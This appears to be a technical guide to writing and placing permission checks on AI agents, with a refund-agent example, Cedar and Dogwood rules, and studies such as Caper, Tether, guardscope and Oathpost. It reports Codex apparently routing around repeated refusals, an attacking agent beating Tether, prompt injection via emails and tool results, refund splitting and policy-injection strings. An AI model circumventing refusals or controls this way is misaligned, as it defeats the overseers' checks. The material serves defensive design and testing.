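**Asking a person** works best when the question comes up rarely, the stakes justify the interruption, and the reviewer knows something that the policy can't express. Deploying a new version of a website twice a week is a good candidate. The prompt should show the effects of the action as well as the command, using facts from the organisation's own records instead of the agent's account. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, also recommends showing whether the action can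 be undone and how. About a third of the respondents who answered its questions on permissions said they had become less careful with requests over time.

The person asked to approve a call must have the authority to decide. In a coding session, the user who gave the task can usually approve a step in it. But a customer talking to the refund agent can't be the one to approve a larger refund. The team also has to decide what happens when nobody answers. If the call goes ahead after a timeout, the ask rule fails open.

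**A second model** is suited to reviewing calls that are too frequent for people to check and too varied for rules, provided the team can tolerate some misses. Most of a coding agent's shell commands fit this description. The model needs a written statement of what the agent may touch, and it should reject any call outside that scope, however low the risk. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, Codex's reviewing model rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only medium in risk, and approved 16 of them, usually because the damage looked small or reversible.

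Deciding whether to show the model tool results is harder. In Yang and colleagues' common test procedure, adding them to a clear scope statement cut misses from 9% to 2%, since a command to cancel job 4471 doesn't show whose job it is. But tool results can carry injected instructions, which is why Anthropic leaves them out. A reasonable compromise is to have the enforcement point look up the few facts that matter, such as the job's owner, and pass only those to the model.

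The reviewer can sometimes see a shell command's effects before deciding whether to allow it. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces Caper, which saves a snapshot of the agent's workspace, runs the command with the network switched off, and gives a reviewing model a short report of what happened. If the model rejects the command, Caper restores the snapshot. The researchers tested it on tasks in which an innocent-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote files. Harm occurred in 62.7% of these tasks with auto mode's own classifier, and in 6.9% when Caper replaced it, using the same underlying model as reviewer. The method works only for effects that stay inside the sandbox, so a shop can't use it to try out a refund.

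A second model is poorly suited to reviewing the refund agent's calls in any case. Auto mode's classifier treats the user's messages as the source of authority, but the messages the refund agent receives come from strangers who want money. A model that checked only whether the user had requested the $640 refund would approve it. To prevent that, the shop would have to give the model its refund policy and the order's history, and instruct it to treat the email as a claim to check. Since the agent handles few large refunds, putting them in a queue is simpler.

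Teams often chain the treatments, with rules first, then a model, then a person for whatever the model blocks. Claude Code does a version of this by returning to manual approval after its classifier repeatedly blocks calls. On Anthropic's own figures, the classifier is a stronger reviewer than a person, so the most suspicious sessions go to the weaker reviewer. A person who knows the classifier has just blocked three calls in a row may pay more attention than the testers did, but the study didn't examine this. When no user is present, Claude Code ends the session instead, which is safer for an agent with lasting powers.

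### What to put in a refusal message

The wording of a refusal affects what the agent does next. If the refund agent receives only "error", it may treat the refusal as a temporary technical fault and try again. The message should therefore make clear that the policy refused the call.

A denial should also give the reason. In one of Caper's test cases, a user asked the agent to deploy a project by running a supplied tool that also overwrites a source file. Caper blocked the command and named the file as the problem. The agent then copied the project into place itself and finished the task without damage. Without the reason, it would not have known which part of the command to avoid.

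The next question is how much a refusal covers. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues in an interview that after several refusals, Codex stopped asking and carried on by another route. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the new route respected the refusals. The researchers distinguish between forbidding one action, such as reading a password file, and forbidding every approach that needs the password. Anthropic and Caper's developers address this in their refusal messages, which instruct the agent to look for a safer way forward and not to get the same result by other means.

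Finally, the agent needs a permitted next step. The refund agent has no tool for contacting the support team, so the enforcement point has to file the case. A suitable message to the agent would be: "Policy refused this refund. Do not split it or try another amount. The support team has the case. Tell the customer that a person will reply."

This message leaves out the $500 limit on purpose, because the agent might repeat it to a customer, who would then ask for $499. Caper's messages similarly name the kind of secret involved without quoting it. But the wording can only influence the agent. If the agent splits the refund anyway, only a rule that limits the total will stop it.

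## Writing the rules

So far the refund agent's policy has been written as a sentence: look up orders, refund less than $500, write to the customer's own address. A decision point can't evaluate a sentence, so someone has to turn it into rules. Cedar is a good language for showing how, because its rules are short and three lines are enough to explain how it combines them.

### From a job description to a policy

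The shop's support manager might describe the job this way: "Answer emails about orders. Refund damaged goods under $500, once per order. Tell the customer what happened." Each task requires a tool, and most of the limits depend on a fact that the decision point will need. It helps to note where each fact will come from before writing any rules.

| Part of the job | Tool | Limit | Source of the fact |
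|---|---|---|---|
| Answer questions about orders | `order_read` | None | None needed |
| Refund damaged goods | `order_refund` | Under $500 | The amount in the call |
| Refund damaged goods | `order_refund` | Once per order | The shop's order record |
| Tell the customer | `email_send` | Customer's own address | The shop's record of the support ticket |

The word "damaged" has no row because no record in the shop's systems shows whether a lamp arrived broken. No rule can check this, so the decision stays with the model. The $500 limit caps what a wrong decision about one order can cost.

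The table becomes three permit rules and one forbid rule:

```
// Look up orders
permit (
  principal == Agent::"refund-agent",
  action == Action::"order_read",
  resource
);

// Refund less than $500
permit (
  principal == Agent::"refund-agent",
  action == Action::"order_refund",
  resource
)
when { context.input.amount_cents > 0 &&
       context.input.amount_cents < 50000 };

// Email the customer who opened the ticket
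permit (
  principal == Agent::"refund-agent",
  action == Action::"email_send",
  resource
)
when { context.input.to == context.ticket.customer_email };

// Never refund the same order twice
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"order_refund",
  resource
)
when { resource.refunded };
```

Each rule has an effect (permit or forbid), a scope in round brackets, and sometimes conditions in curly brackets. A bare `resource` or `principal` in the scope matches anything. Amounts are in cents because Cedar has no floating-point numbers. The first half of the refund condition excludes negative amounts, which would otherwise pass the $500 check. If the email tool gained a CC field, the email rule could permit messages copied to unapproved recipients. Adding `&& !(context.input has cc)` to the rule would prevent this.

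AWS's *Policy Overview* contains almost the same refund rule, for a user named "refund-agent" and amounts below 500. In that product, the resource is the whole gateway instead of one order, and plain rules can use only the tool's arguments and the user's login token, so the check for an earlier refund would have to happen elsewhere, for instance in the refund tool.

### Evaluating five calls by hand

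Cedar compares a call with each rule's scope first. If the principal, action and resource all match, it works through the conditions. Each rule comes out as true, false or an error, and Cedar combines the results as follows:

1. If any forbid rule is true, the decision is deny.
2. Otherwise, if any permit rule is true, the decision is allow.
3. Otherwise, the decision is deny.

The order of the rules in the file doesn't matter. Cedar's designers wanted people to be able to read a forbid rule without knowing which permit rules exist now or will exist later.

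Take the $38 refund for the broken lamp. The rules for `order_read` and `email_send` are false because the action doesn't match. The refund permit is true, since 3,800 cents is between 0 and 50,000. The forbid rule matches the action, but the lamp order has `refunded` set to false, so the rule is false too. No forbid rule is true and one permit rule is, so Cedar allows the call. The same steps give these results for five calls:

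| Call | True permit rule | True forbid rule | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund $38 on the lamp order | Refund under $500 | None | Allow |
| Refund $640 on another order | None | None | Deny |
| Refund $38 on the lamp order again | Refund under $500 | No second refund | Deny |
| Email an address that isn't the customer's | None | None | Deny |
| Use any of the nine other tools | None | None | Deny |

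Cedar also returns the IDs of the rules that determined the decision. This list contains the forbid rule for the repeated $38 refund and is empty for the $640 refund. The enforcement point can use the difference to choose its refusal message, because the large refund should go to the support team's queue and the repeated one probably shouldn't.

The new forbid rule also blocks attempts to split a $640 refund into two of $320, provided the shop marks the order as refunded before the second call arrives. But a customer who receives two broken lamps in one order and reports the second a day later will have to wait for a person.

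### Permit rules add up

Suppose a colleague wants the refund agent to compile a monthly report and adds this rule:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"refund-agent",
  action in [Action::"order_read", Action::"order_refund"],
  resource
);
```

The colleague probably meant "let it see orders and refunds". But Cedar needs only one matching permit rule to allow a request, and this one matches refunds of any size, so the $640 refund now goes through. The original rule's $500 limit is still in the file, but it no longer restricts anything.

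A limit that must hold whatever anyone adds later therefore belongs in a forbid rule:

```
forbid (
  principal == Agent::"refund-agent",
  action == Action::"order_refund",
  resource
)
unless { context.input.amount_cents < 50000 };
```

The drawback is that the $500 figure now appears twice, and someone who raises it in one place may forget the other. The lower figure then applies, which is the safer outcome.

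Software that assembles rules out of text can also produce broad permits. In an example from Cedar's security guide, a program pastes a user's input into the first position of a permit rule. An attacker enters `principal,action,resource); //`, which ends the rule early and comments out the rest, so the rule permits everyone to do everything. Cedar offers policy templates with fixed slots to prevent this, and a platform that generates rules for each customer or task should use them.

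The guide also warns against reusable names. If the shop retires its refund agent and a team later names a different agent "refund-agent", the new one inherits any permit rules left behind. Identifying each agent in the rules by a random ID, with its name in a comment, avoids this. The examples here use names only because they are easier to read.

### A missing attribute can switch off a forbid rule

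The fraud rule described earlier failed because Cedar skips a rule that reads a missing field. In the source code of version 4.11.0, skipping the rule is the only way Cedar handles errors.

One Cloud Please's *Cedar* (2023), a post on an engineer's blog, has a more worrying example. A policy lets everyone connect to every server, then forbids connections to the administrators' server unless `context.viaAdminNetwork == true`. The application sets that key only for calls from the administrators' network. The forbid rule is meant to block all other calls, but the key is missing from them, so Cedar skips the rule and the connection succeeds.

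The refund agent's forbid rule has the same weakness if the shop imported old orders without a `refunded` field. There are two ways to repair it, and they look much alike:

```
// Missing field: the forbid rule does not apply
when { resource has refunded && resource.refunded }

// Missing field: the forbid rule applies
unless { resource has refunded && !resource.refunded }
```

Both versions remove the error, but only the second blocks a refund when nobody knows whether the shop has already paid one. It may also block refunds on ordinary orders that lack the field, but the support team will notice that sooner than they would a double payment.

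A schema, which lists the entities, actions and attributes that rules may mention, helps catch such errors early. Cedar's validator uses the schema to reject any rule that reads an optional attribute without first checking that it exists. Rules that pass validation don't cause errors at run time, provided the requests and records also fit the schema. However, the validator would accept both repairs above, because the schema doesn't specify which one the shop wants.

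It also catches misspelt names. Cedar ignores a rule whose conditions are never true, so a forbid rule with a typo in the action's name does nothing. Action names are easy to get wrong with AWS's product because the older overview joins the gateway's target name and the tool's name with two underscores, while AWS's *Policy Integration Examples* requires three.

Some errors stay hidden until an emergency. One Cloud Please describes a rule that permits logins from the main site or by an emergency account, with a typo in the second condition. Cedar doesn't evaluate the second half of an "or" when the first is true, so the rule works until the main site goes down and the emergency account can't log in.

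### Who supplies the facts

A rule is only as reliable as the values it compares. In the refund agent's policy, everything under `context.input` comes from the model and everything under `context.ticket` comes from the shop's records, so a reviewer can quickly check where the values in each condition come from.

Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building agents, makes a similar split. Its *Cedar Authorization* puts the tool's arguments under `context.input`, and the number of calls so far, the hour and the user's role under `context.session`. If the toolkit can't identify the user, it denies every call.

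A rule's conditions should not rely on information the model supplies about itself or its task. A rule such as `when { context.input.manager_approved }` permits any refund for which the model sets that argument to true, and an instruction in a customer's email can cause it to do so. The approval has to come from the system where managers record approvals. Similarly, if the model supplies the ticket ID to the enforcement point, an injected instruction can make it name another customer's ticket and write to that customer's address.

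Cedar's guide also recommends putting data into a standard form before the check. If the shop's records hold "anna@example.com" and the model writes "Anna@Example.com", the email rule blocks a legitimate message. Spelling differences are more dangerous in forbid rules, where a mismatch lets the call through.

### Why permitting a shell permits almost anything

All of this assumes that a call's name and arguments reveal what it will do. That is true of `order_refund` but not of a coding agent's shell, whose only argument is a line of text that can start any program on the machine.

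Suppose a team permits shell calls when `context.input.command like "python3 *"`. Cedar has no pattern matching more precise than this kind of wildcard. The rule matches every Python script, including one the agent just wrote with its file-editing tool. Narrowing the pattern to `"python3 report.py*"` doesn't help much. The agent may be able to edit `report.py`, and the pattern also matches `python3 report.py; curl ...`, where the shell runs a second command after the semicolon.

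The permit therefore covers whatever the agent's account on that machine can do, including things that other rules forbid. If the machine holds a password for the shop's payment system, a script can use it to issue a $640 refund directly. The agent never calls `order_refund`, so the decision point never checks the amount.

Chen and Lin found that lists of forbidden commands can be bypassed, and lists of permitted ones have the same problem as soon as they include an interpreter. It is safer to replace the shell with tools that each do one thing, such as a `run_tests` tool that takes no arguments. If the work needs a shell, the limits have to apply to the machine the shell runs on.

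### The same lists under different precedence

Not every product follows Cedar's three steps, so someone who knows them may misread another product's rules. Azure SRE Agent, Microsoft's agent for running cloud systems, also has lists of allow, ask and deny patterns. According to Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies*, the agent checks deny first, then allow, then ask, so an allow rule overrides an ask rule. Docker's configuration works the same way, but Claude Code's does not.

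Only an administrator can write deny and ask rules, but any user can add an allow rule for their own conversation and so remove a confirmation step that the administrator set up. Microsoft presents this as a feature for people who have already checked a tool. In the agent's autonomous mode, ask rules don't block any calls, because the product approves them automatically.

Cedar and Azure SRE Agent differ most in what happens when no rule matches. Cedar denies the call. Azure SRE Agent falls back on its other settings and runs the call unless one of them requires approval for the tool. An administrator can't make this default-deny by adding a deny rule for `*`, because deny rules override allow rules and the agent would have no tools. An ask rule for `*` combined with a list of allowed tools comes close, but only while a person is reviewing.

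A hook, which is a script that runs before the rules, could block every tool that isn't on a list. But a hook that returns "allow" overrides even an administrator's deny rule, so a reviewer can't tell what the rules enforce without reading the hooks. The rules also can't express the refund agent's $500 limit, because they match arguments only for tools that run commands.

### Limits that depend on earlier calls

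A Cedar rule gives the same answer to the same request, whatever the agent did before. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) notes that developers often pair Cedar with a store of facts for this reason. The refund agent's forbid rule already works this way, because the shop's database records the first refund and the rule reads the result.

That approach fails if the agent sends two $320 refunds at the same moment. Both checks read the order record before either payment has changed it, so both pass.

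In the summer of 2026, AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar for rules about sequences of calls. Any Cedar rule is also a valid Dogwood rule, and the default is still to deny. Dogwood adds a `when temporal` block, which can refer to earlier events in the same session. The policy engine records a request event when it authorises a call and a response event when the tool succeeds. Dogwood evaluates the temporal condition from these events and passes the result to Cedar in the context before Cedar decides.

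AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* includes a spending cap that would suit the refund agent. It forbids the call once the amounts requested within a time window reach a limit. With a limit of $500 per session, the first $320 refund passes. Dogwood denies the second because the total includes the request under review, which brings it to $640.

A spending cap can fail if its rule adds up responses instead of requests. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) recounts AWS's example of three $2,000 transfers that arrive together under a $5,000 cap. A rule that adds up responses allows all three, because no responses have come back yet. Changing one word makes the rule add up requests, and it then denies the third transfer. The drawback of this safer version is that a refund still counts towards the total even if the payment system then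 rejects it.

Dogwood can also restrict where a value comes from. One of AWS's examples permits a transfer only to an account number that a lookup returned earlier in the session. Claude Code's reviewing model can't make that check because it doesn't receive tool results.

The main weakness is that Dogwood's history covers only one session, and the caller chooses the session's ID, so a new ID resets the total to zero. AWS says such limits don't hold against a determined caller. If the shop's own software opens one session for each ticket, the model can't reset the total, but a customer can by sending a second email. To enforce a limit per customer, the shop needs to keep a running total in its database, and the refund system should update that total in the same step that approves the payment.

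AWS's *Temporal policies* lists further restrictions. A time window can't exceed 24 hours. Adding or changing a temporal rule ends all open sessions, and new sessions start with an empty history, so a routine rule change resets every total. Cedar's automated analysis is also unavailable for temporal rules, and InfoQ reports that AWS made Dogwood a separate language for this reason.

Dogwood works on a record of tool calls, so, like Cedar, it cannot determine what a shell command does. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), a research system from Google DeepMind, runs each command in a temporary copy of the file system and records the requests that the command makes to the operating system. It holds any network traffic at a proxy. From these records it infers simple actions such as "copy" or "upload" and checks them against a policy written in its own language. If the policy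 allows every action, Tether makes the changes permanent. Otherwise it discards them.

Tether keeps track of earlier commands by labelling files. In the paper's example, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential server list over it, and runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload but blocks the second, because the copy gave the report the label "sensitive". It would still block the second upload if the agent had first passed the list through ten temporary files.

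Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks for coding agents. Tether blocked all 344 attacks it could model and wrongly blocked 4.7% of 1,590 harmless runs. On the same runs, auto mode's classifier blocked 91.6% of the attacks and 9.7% of the harmless runs. When the classifier was given Tether's policy as text, it blocked only 3.5% of the harmless runs, but it also blocked fewer attacks (89.2%).

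The perfect score covers only the runs that Tether could model. It excludes runs with background processes or databases, which Tether can't follow in detail and can only block outright. The researchers estimate that 28% of the runs in one benchmark and 22% in the other depend on what the content means, such as malicious code in a file the agent is allowed to edit. No monitor of this kind can catch those. The team also refined its 24-rule policy by testing it on benchmark runs, so the rate of wrong refusals would probably be higher on unfamiliar work.

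Even within its scope, Tether was easy to get wrong. An attacking agent beat an early version in 40% of attempts, partly because the software did not account for hard links, which give one file two names. After three rounds of repairs, the rate fell to zero in tests with one attacking model and ten tasks. The published policies also list dangerous data flows and end in "default allow", which lets everything else through, although the policy language supports default deny.

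### Permissions computed for each task

When an agent handles many kinds of task, a fixed policy has to permit everything that any task might need, so most of its permissions are unnecessary most of the time. Sapien deals with this by writing a new policy for every request. Other systems divide the work between language models and fixed rules differently.

Progent, from 2025, keeps a list of rules about tool names and arguments and can change the list while the agent works. For each change, a solver (a program that reasons about logical formulas) determines whether the new rules allow more or fewer calls than the old ones. A system can then check changes that widen permissions more carefully than changes that narrow them.

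*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) prepares its rules before deployment. A language model drafts them from tool documentation, harmless tasks and past failures. A solver then searches for any situation in which the rules would break a stated safety requirement. If it finds one, the model revises the rules, and an administrator reviews the final set. At run time, the system reduces each call to a short list of facts, such as whether the task permits this tool and whether an argument came from untrusted text. It then applies the fixed rules to those facts to decide whether to allow the call. A language model still fills in some of the facts, so a mistake about where an argument came from can lead to a wrong decision.

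The researchers tested both systems on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark in which legitimate tasks often depend on instructions from third parties. These are the results with one of the four models, DeepSeek-v4-pro:

| | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: attacks succeeded | AgentDyn: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 87.8% | 6.1% | 76.7% | 8.6% |
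| Progent | 81.6% | 0.8% | 21.7% | 1.4% |
| ActGov | 75.5% | 0.0% | 60.0% | 0.7% |

The completion figures are for tasks without an attack. Progent completed more of AgentDojo's tidier tasks than ActGov did, but its completion rate fell sharply on AgentDyn. Its scores come from a competitor's paper, and Progent's own developers might have configured it better.

ActGov's figures are less impressive when compared with the first row. On AgentDyn, it prevented about eight successful attacks per hundred attempts, but agents completed about 17 fewer tasks per hundred. That trade-off is good for an agent that moves money but poor for one that drafts meeting notes.

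The rules also didn't carry over to new work. With rules developed on AgentDojo, the agent completed 10% of the tasks in AgentDyn. It completed 22.4% of AgentDojo's tasks with rules developed on AgentDyn. No attack succeeded in either case, because the rules blocked nearly everything unfamiliar. A team that adopts this approach should expect to rebuild its rules whenever the agent's work changes.

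A simpler method is to predict the permissions from the task description before the agent starts. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested this with 600 invented office tasks, 15 permissions and six departments. The system granted a permission only if the department's role included it, a small language model trained on 500 of the tasks predicted that the task needed it, and it didn't form a forbidden combination with other permissions, such as reading a database and contacting outside websites.

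Noyan compared each arrangement with an agent that holds all 15 permissions, counting riskier permissions more heavily. Role limits alone removed 27.9% of the weighted total, and adding the prediction raised this to 84.4%. But these figures also include the removal of permissions that the task needs. The combined system withheld at least one necessary permission in 23% of the 100 test tasks. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system must keep this rate under 10% and its precision at 0.90 or above, and no version met both conditions.

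Forbidding certain combinations of permissions made no difference when the prediction was working. With the prediction switched off, it removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the weighted permissions in three departments, but it also blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. In Engineering and Security, the system removed web access because those roles could also read a database. Data and Analytics was exempt from that rule but lost web access under another one, because its role could also read uploaded files. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 never needed both permissions in the combination that blocked them. Noyan suggests waiting until an agent has used one permission and then refusing the other. Dogwood can express that kind of rule, but the study didn't test it.

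All 600 tasks were harmless, so the study doesn't show how well the prediction holds up when an attacker writes part of the task description. For someone writing rules by hand, Noyan's most useful finding may be that a single permission, `database_read`, accounted for 34% of the weighted excess that the prediction still granted. That permission covers both public price lists and payroll, so a classifier can't grant access to one without the other. Splitting it in two would probably help more than improving the model.

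The refund agent doesn't need any of this machinery, because its job never changes. But each ticket concerns one customer, and the shop's records already show which one. One added condition on the `order_read` rule uses that fact:

```
when { resource.customer_id == context.ticket.customer_id }
```

The agent could then read only the orders of the customer it is answering. The same rule covers different orders for each ticket, without a language model having to predict anything.

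## Placing the checks so that every action meets one

The added condition on `order_read` limits the refund agent to one customer's orders, but only for calls that reach the decision point. On a route without an enforcement point, nothing evaluates the rules, so the policy is effectively default-allow.

Suppose a developer at the shop wants faster refunds and moves the refund code from the shop's server into the agent's own program. Those calls no longer pass through the gateway, so a $640 refund goes through. The decision log has no entry for that refund, so reading it won't reveal the problem. Complete mediation therefore depends on where the checks are placed as well as on the rules.

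Gaps like this can appear without an attacker or a misbehaving model. Markus Eisele describes one in DZone's *AI Coding Agent Guardrails* (2026). He wanted a coding agent to edit only a project's source and test directories, so he attached a check to the tool `write_file`. The agent made both of its edits with another tool, `apply_diff`, which the check didn't cover. The edits were in permitted directories and the test passed, so he noticed the gap only when he read the list of tool calls. He then extended the check to four editing tools, and it blocked a permitted edit because the arguments weren't in the documented field.

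### What each position can see

The studies *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, November 2026) and *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, November 2026) help compare the usual positions for a check.

| Position | What it sees | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapper inside the agent's process | Tool name, all arguments, the tool's definition | Tools that nobody wrapped; often the network destination |
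| Tool gateway | Name and arguments of each call sent through it | Everything that doesn't go through it |
| Network proxy | Destination and the main fields of a web request | The tool's definition; actions that stay on the machine |
| Coding agent's pre-tool hook | Tool name and input, as the coding agent reports them | What a shell command does once it starts |
| Operating system | Files, connections and processes | Which tool or session an action belongs to; the content sent |

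These differences determine which rules a check in each position can enforce. A wrapper or a gateway can apply the refund agent's $500 limit, and so can a proxy if the amount is a main field of the request. The operating system can stop the agent's program from contacting the payment server, but it can't distinguish a $38 refund from a $640 one.

A wrapper requires access to the agent's code, but a proxy also works for agents whose code the operator doesn't control. Monitoring the operating system produces a noisier record because it includes activity from programs unrelated to the agent.

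A gateway is much stronger if the network blocks every other outgoing connection from the agent's machine. This block is crude because it doesn't apply the policy and stops harmless connections too, but it needs no information about tools or arguments. The shop can also keep the refund agent's payment credentials only on the gateway's side. The developer's faster refund code would then have failed on its first run instead of working unnoticed.

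An enforcement point can also lack a fact that a rule needs. In Oathpost, the system that Shaw studied, a rule about a call's destination doesn't apply to a call that arrives without one, so the decision point allows the call even if the rule was meant to permit only a short list of destinations. The record marks the rule as not applicable, so a careful reader could find the gap. An operator who writes such a list but deploys only a gateway with no destination settings gets no control over destinations.

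### Measuring coverage with guardscope

Toyoda and colleagues built guardscope to measure which of an agent's actions a control checks. They listed 15 paths by which a model's decision can take effect, including calls to remote and local tool servers, file operations, new processes, network connections, scheduled jobs and work handed to sub-agents. They also described eight designs, ranging from no control, through gateways and checks inside the agent's program, to enforcement in the kernel (the core of the operating system, which handles files, processes and connections).

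The method's static stage examines a control's source code to predict which of the 15 paths the control can check, and gives evidence for each verdict. Its empirical stage deploys the control and runs 15 fixed actions through a real agent program. This stage replays a script instead of using a language model, so every run performs the same actions.

Guardscope first sends one action that the policy must refuse, and starts measuring only after the control has refused it and the refusal has appeared in the log. A control may have started without yet enforcing anything, and a measurement taken then would count actions as unchecked even though the control normally checks them.

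A separate sensor records the activity visible to the kernel during the run. guardscope treats the control's log as unverified and compares it with the sensor's record. An action is "checked" if it crossed an enforcement point, "bypassed" if it took effect without crossing one, and "prevented" if something outside the policy, such as a network filter, stopped it. guardscope accepts a logged refusal only if the sensor's record contains no trace of the action.

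Coverage depended mainly on where the checks were placed. According to the design analysis, a plain gateway checks one of the 15 paths, an agent program's own permission system checks five, and a kernel control could check 13. Five paths cross no enforcement point outside the kernel. Adding a gateway to the program's own checks gives the policy more facts to use but covers none of those five.

The real deployments checked fewer actions than a control in the kernel could in principle. One design, which combined a gateway with the agent program's permission system, checked all seven tool calls but none of the other eight actions. ActPlane, a research system that works in the kernel, checked seven actions but missed all seven tool calls, because it monitors only some kinds of kernel event. Going by these counts, the two together would have checked 14 of the 15 actions. Toyoda and colleagues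 also recommend combining controls at different layers. Among the existing products they classified, gateways were the largest group, and ActPlane was the only one that enforced an agent policy in the kernel.

The workload exercised only four of the 15 paths, so most of the coverage figures rest on analysis of the designs. The list of paths may also be incomplete, since the researchers drew it up in discussion with two AI models and there is no proof that it covers every path. Counting an action as "checked" means only that a rule was applied to it, and the rule itself may be bad.

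The number of check positions an agent needs depends on its tools. The refund agent has no shell and edits no files, so a gateway and a network block may be enough. A coding agent runs commands and edits files, so it needs a check in its own program for tool calls and operating system limits on what the commands then do.

### One policy at four enforcement points

The same policy can have different effects at different enforcement points if one of them drops an argument or changes a number on the way to the decision point. Shaw tested for this in Oathpost, which has one decision point serving four enforcement points: a wrapper, a gateway, a network proxy and a hook for coding agents.

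The test used 180 cases from Oathpost's test suite and 1,360 generated ones, which varied details such as number formats, network addresses and the spelling of tool names. Shaw sent each case through every enforcement point that could carry it and used the wrapper's result as the baseline. A recorder captured each request to the decision point and the answer it returned, while a dummy tool showed whether the call had run.

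| Enforcement point | Cases that matched the wrapper | Cases that differed | Cases it couldn't carry | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapper | Baseline | Baseline | 0 | 39.5 ms |
| Hook | 347 | 0 | 1,188 | 43.9 ms |
| Network proxy | 1,173 | 0 | 367 | 54.7 ms |
| Tool gateway | 345 | 0 | 1,195 | 91.8 ms |

All 1,865 comparisons matched, including the result of each rule and the content of the audit record. But the gateway and the hook could each be tested on fewer than a quarter of the 1,540 cases. The way the test software drove them accounts for 878 of the gateway's missing cases and 857 of the hook's, so a different set-up might cover more of the policy. Until someone tries one, the agreement provides little evidence about how those two points handle rules on destinations or delegated authority.

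The hook's row is five cases short because the hook never consulted the decision point in those five. The hook measures the size of the tool's input before it asks for a decision. Its measuring routine couldn't process certain argument values, and the hook treated every such error as "input too large" and stopped. The decision point could have processed those values, and it refused the same calls when they came through the other three enforcement points.

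In a fail-closed session, the hook then refused the call but left no decision record. In a fail-open session, it returned no verdict and only increased a counter of missing evidence, so the coding agent's own permission system had to decide whether the call ran. Oathpost fails open by default, even for roles whose policy is set to enforced. Shaw demonstrated the fault using only the hook and a stand-in decision point, so the study doesn't show what a real coding agent would have done.

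None of the hand-written test cases contained such a value, so only the generated ones exposed the fault. The fault was in a check that ran before the policy was consulted, in code that someone reviewing the rules would have no reason to open.

Shaw then deliberately introduced ten types of fault into the enforcement points. The test suite flagged all 2,660 combinations of case and fault in which the fault could change anything. One fault removed the arguments from the request to the decision point. In 120 of the 217 cases with this fault, the decision changed, and the comparison with the wrapper caught it. In the other 97, the decision stayed the same, and the missing arguments were visible only in the recorded request.

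A gateway can drop part of a call without changing the decision. Suppose the refund agent's gateway omits the CC field from every query to the decision point. Decisions stay the same until the shop adds its condition against copied messages. The decision point then allows those messages because the queries contain no CC field. A test that compared the recorded request with the original call would have found the defect before any rule depended on the field.

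In mutation testing, which introduces small deliberate errors and counts how many the tests catch, the tests missed 73 of 149 errors in the code of the enforcement points. Some of these didn't change behaviour or were in code that the tests never ran, but at least one gap was real. The packaged test cases still passed when the gateway or the proxy dropped the field that records on whose authority a call is made.

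As an extra safeguard, Oathpost's decision point evaluates every call with two separately written policy engines and gives no decision if they disagree about which rules failed. Shaw planted 350 errors in the engines and the code they share, and 343 produced a result. The engines disagreed on at least one case for 228 of these (66%), while 86 (25%) went unnoticed, again including some harmless ones. Comparing the engines can't expose an error in code they share, and five such errors were caught only because a person had written down the right answer to a test case.

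The latencies come from one laptop and include the time to save the audit record. The hook's figure leaves out the time a coding agent takes to start it. At these speeds, using the gateway instead of the wrapper would add about ten seconds to a task of 200 calls, which probably matters less than what is visible from each position.

The study covers one system, and Shaw built the system, the tests and the planted faults. It is good evidence that such defects can occur and that comparing requests finds them, but not of how common they are in other products.

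### Testing what happens in an outage

Claude Code's pre-tool hooks fail open by default, as Oathpost does. If a hook crashes, can't start or times out, the call continues through the normal permission rules. Anthropic warns that a hook with a mistyped path never runs, and the sign of this is an error notice in the session's transcript. A script that ends with exit code 1, the conventional sign of failure, also lets the call continue unless its output specifies otherwise, while exit code 2 blocks it. Since version 2.1.295, a team can set `onFailure` to `"block"` so that a failed hook stops the call.

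*Hooks*, the documentation for another coding tool, Cursor, describes the same default and a `failClosed` setting that reverses it. A general pre-tool hook can return "ask", but Cursor doesn't currently enforce that answer. A team that tests its hooks only on a laptop would also miss gaps in coverage, because Cursor's cloud agents run the general pre-tool hook but not the one dedicated to MCP calls, and they don't load hooks from a user's home directory.

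Some designs, such as *Faramesh* (2026), a control system for agents, let no action run without an explicit permit. If the component that decides crashes or times out, the system refuses the action. This describes the design, so a team still has to confirm that its own installation behaves this way.

Deliberately causing an outage shows whether actions still meet a check when part of the permission system fails. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) tested Oathpost this way, sending 17,810 calls through its wrapper both in normal operation and while killing the decision point, its database or its cache. The wrapper refused 364 calls from a role set to fail closed, and no call from that role ran without a recorded permission. Calls from a second role, set to fail open, continued throughout. Of these, 103 ran without a decision, and each left a marker recording that.

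A slow component can be nearly as bad as a failed one. In a separate set of runs, Shaw delayed traffic between the decision point and its database by 50 milliseconds in each direction, and only about 12% of the requests sent during the delay received a decision. Overload has a similar effect, because the decision point turns away requests beyond a fixed number and the caller can't distinguish that from an outage. A fail-open system may therefore stop enforcing its policy when it is busiest.

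In the same experiments, Oathpost saved each decision before answering, and every decision that a client received in 70 runs with 155,946 requests was in the log. But the log also contained 287 requests that got no answer, so an "allow" entry doesn't prove that the call ran. Shaw then changed a setting so that the database confirmed entries before saving them to disk. In five runs, crashes erased seven decisions that clients had already received, and the log's tamper check still passed each time because the missing entries were the newest ones. To detect such a loss, a tester needs a separate list of the calls sent.

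### An acceptance procedure

A team can combine these methods into a test that it runs before an agent starts work. A script should send the calls, because a model asked to make a forbidden call may decline, and the tester could mistake that refusal for a working check.

1. List every route by which the agent can act. The list should cover each tool server, built-in tools, programs the agent can start, network connections, scheduled jobs and sub-agents. Beside each route, note which enforcement point checks it and which facts that point can supply to the rules. Remove the routes that the agent doesn't need.
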